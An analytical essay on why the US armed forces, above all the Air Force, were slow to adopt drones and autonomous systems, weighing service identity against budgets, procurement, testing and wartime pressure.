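On 6 December 2023 a pilot and sensor operator from the 27th Special Operations Wing in New Mexico controlled three Reapers at once for about 30 minutes. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that they moved the aircraft's holding patterns and made a climb and a descent, while ordinary ground stations handled take-off and landing. An official Air Force photo caption called this the "first attempt" to operate several remote aircraft from a single point of control. The Air Force had already done so over Iraq seventeen years earlier, which the service or the caption's writer had apparently forgotten.

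The flight was one step in a five-phase plan that ends with small, mobile teams directing mixed groups of drones. But in *Understanding AFSOC's Adaptive Airborne Enterprise*, Givens described one crew per Reaper as "the status quo".

Lieutenant General Tony Bauernfeind, who led Air Force special operations, complained in 2023 that keeping one Reaper overhead took more than 150 people. "That doesn't seem too unmanned to me," he said. Giving each pilot more aircraft would reduce that number only slightly, because most of those people do other jobs, such as maintaining the aircraft or operating sensors. Suppose each continuous patrol needs ten pilots to cover every shift. Four patrols then take about 600 people, including 40 pilots. If one pilot could always fly four aircraft, the service would need ten pilots instead of 40, which would cut the total by 5%. That would still have helped the Air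 Force of the 2010s, because it was short of pilots.

The Air Force now accepts that one person can direct several drones, since it wants each fighter pilot to direct several Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Software has improved a great deal since 2006, and that may fully explain the change. But the plan also keeps a fighter pilot in charge of the formation, so it requires less change in identity than having a sergeant direct four armed jets from a console. A fair test of whether identity matters would be whether the Air Force lets ground operators direct these drones when that works just as well.

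### How the Predator fleet grew anyway

Kinney and Rayman, two officers writing in the Army War College's online journal War Room, describe how little the Air Force wanted the Predator at first. Army, Navy and Marine pilots flew its first combat deployment, from Albania in 1995, and the Air Force sent no pilots. When Navy officers briefed Air Combat Command's staff on the aircraft, the audience of fighter, bomber and spy-plane pilots responded with "scoffing laughs".

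General Ronald Fogleman, then Air Force chief of staff, overrode these attitudes and won control of the Predator programme for his service in 1997. General John Jumper pushed to arm the aircraft. Both men were fighter pilots, so belonging to the dominant group did not determine what they thought. The Predator was flying over Afghanistan within days of the September 2001 attacks and fired its first missile in combat on 7 October.

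Demand from ground commanders then increased the use of drones, which persuasion had failed to do. Between 2007 and 2015 the number of continuous drone patrols grew by 800%, according to Kinney and Rayman. In 2015 the Air Force won permission to reduce them from 65 to 60 because it could not train crews fast enough. If the 800% growth is measured to that peak of 65, there were about seven patrols in 2007.

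Resistance did not stop the fleet from growing, but it may have affected how well the service looked after its drone crews. They worked long shifts for years at remote bases, with poor chances of promotion, and many left. Some told Air Force researchers that the service's reluctance to improve their conditions had added to their desire to leave. An enthusiastic service might also have struggled with such fast growth, but it would have been less likely to promote drone pilots at lower rates than other pilots when it was desperate to keep them.

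In its defence bill for 2017, Congress eventually required the Air Force to train enlisted drone pilots, as the other services did. The Air Force began with the Global Hawk, an unarmed reconnaissance drone that already had more officer pilots than it needed. Kinney and Rayman see this as evasion. The Air Force may instead have been looking for instructors. Lieutenant General Robert Otto, a former intelligence chief, had said that they were the real shortage, and a programme with surplus pilots is a sensible place to find some. But training enlisted pilots for the Global Hawk did not directly relieve the overworked crews of the armed drones.

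### Other reasons for slow adoption

Culture is only one of eight barriers that Steckler identifies in his study of military AI for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The others are technical problems, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, the difficulty of fitting new systems into units, and the need for human approval. He draws on interviews and his own service, but does not try to measure how much delay each barrier causes.

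Replicator, a Pentagon programme announced in 2023, was supposed to deliver several thousand expendable autonomous systems within two years but delivered only hundreds. Two officials who worked on it blamed bureaucracy. The programme had no budget line of its own, so it depended on the services' money and contracts, and a committee of the services chose the aircraft. Most of those delivered were Switchblade munitions, which cost about $100,000 each, while most of Ukraine's expendable drones cost less than $1,000. The committee may have lacked technical expertise, as Steckler suggests, or its members may have preferred a familiar product from an American company. American law and policy also restrict the use of Chinese parts in weapons, which makes cheap drones much harder to build.

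Money and politics can also produce decisions that look like resistance to drones. The Air Force has tried for more than a decade to retire the Global Hawk because it wanted to spend the money on a drone that could better survive enemy jamming, and Congress has repeatedly stopped it. Similarly, Scharre noted in 2014 that unmanned systems received only 5 percent of research and procurement spending. But drones are often cheaper than manned aircraft, and the figure doesn't show how much a neutral buyer would have spent.

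| Explanation | What it accounts for | What it has trouble with |
|---|---|---|
| Immature technology | The Air Force's neglect of its 2006 control station | The unspent money for improving that technology |
| Budgets and politics | Old programmes surviving at the expense of new ones | Different choices by services that answer to the same Congress |
| Procurement rules | Replicator's small deliveries | Units leaving behind drones they already had |
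| Law and policy | Caution about weapons that choose their own targets | Resistance to unarmed or remotely piloted aircraft |
| Service identity | The Army and Air Force each resisting what the other accepted | The growth of the Predator fleet |

Service identity seems to affect adoption most when an unmanned system threatens the service's central occupation and no war is forcing a decision. It probably matters much less for mine-clearing robots, because few people join the military to clear mines. This conclusion depends on a handful of American cases, most of them described by people who were arguing for more drones.

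War weakens several of these barriers at once, so rapid wartime adoption does not show which one had delayed it. Steckler reports that even senior Ukrainians at first resisted small piloted attack drones because they seemed too crude. They changed their minds when the front line needed the drones, but by then Ukraine also had more money for drones, looser rules and much better information about what worked. It now approves some unmanned systems in two weeks, compared with one to two years before 2022. Ukrainian units carried out their robot assaults after all of these changes.

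### When resistance is useful

Resistance to drones is sometimes justified, as it was when American helicopter units left their Shadow drones behind. In Iraq in 2006, a task force paired Apache attack helicopters with drones, and its aviation commander says this raised the share of successful missions from 80% to as much as 95%. From 2014 the Army tried to repeat that success by putting Shadows and Apaches in the same squadrons. But the Shadow took too long to launch, could not fly in wind and rain that an Apache could handle, and distracted already busy pilots. One company commander told Steckler that his unit left its Shadows at home because "more reliable and lethal" surveillance aircraft were available.

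The aviators' complaints were about the Shadow's performance, and a better drone would have resolved them. Infantry brigades had valued the Shadow when they used it only to watch the ground, so the aviators were not necessarily prejudiced against drones. The Army's mistake was keeping the pairing for too long, until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

Major General Michael Lundy, who ran the Army's aviation centre, gave a different kind of reason in 2016 for not buying more drones. "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms," he said. That loss matters if the manned aircraft would have been more useful, but someone has to compare the two. An objection to drones deserves less weight when no test result could remove it, or when the objector controls the money for the test and won't spend it. By that standard, the Air Force's treatment of Gates's $50 million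 looks like obstruction, while the Apache crews' complaints do not.

During the fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, an American warship's captain postponed an AI-based software update because of doubts about using it in combat. Steckler attributes the decision to missing doctrine and training, but it is hard to judge. The captain may have given up a better defence against missiles. However, a crew under attack knows the faults of its old software and has had no time to discover those of the new one, so waiting until the ship left the area could well have been safer.

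Soldiers died in Vietnam because the armed forces rushed the M-16 rifle into service when it was prone to jamming. Soldiers also died in Iraq while American units waited years for vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs. The right amount of testing depends on how much harm a failure would do. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that his unit did not worry about unreliable new drones, because "if something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That approach is sensible for a cheap drone that flies away from its operator, but it would be reckless for a jet that flies beside a crewed one or a gun that must distinguish soldiers from civilians.

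For this reason Steckler wants to preserve testing and human responsibility for force while removing other barriers. But in May 2025 the Pentagon ordered cuts of about 74% to the staff of its operational test office and 80% to its budget. The cuts could bring equipment to units sooner, but they could also slow adoption, because crews who cannot rely on official tests have more reason to leave a new system unused until others have tried it.

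Air Force leaders faced a similar problem with AI in September 2026. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reported that making leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents would take new doctrine, training and permissions. These would help a cautious operator in ways that encouragement would not, because an airman who doesn't know whether she may act on an AI's recommendation, or who will answer for it if she does, has a good reason to ignore it. According to MeriTalk, Joe Chapa, the Air Force's director of innovation, has likewise argued that trust depends on leadership, culture and managing risk as well as on being able to see how the software works.

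Companies that sell the equipment tend to describe the problem as one of persuasion. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) quotes Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of Epirus, which makes energy weapons for use against drones. He said that operators with only seconds to respond must already trust the weapon before they will "push that button", and he expects humans to move gradually out of the loop. He is right that operators need that trust before an attack, but he has a product to sell, and they should want to know how often it has failed in tests before deciding how much to trust it.

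Operators can also influence equipment before the service buys it in quantity. In spring 2026, the Air Force unit that works out how to use the Collaborative Combat Aircraft ran a series of flights in which operational airmen, rather than engineers or test pilots, controlled the prototypes, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. Such flights should reveal practical faults early, provided the airmen can report them without harming their careers.

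Steckler recommends anonymous channels for such reports, and his experience suggests why they might help. In 2021 the Army named his squadron its best aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to pairing Apaches with Shadows. A commander who had reported that the pairing didn't work would probably not have won the award, even though the report would have been correct and the Army ended the pairing years later.
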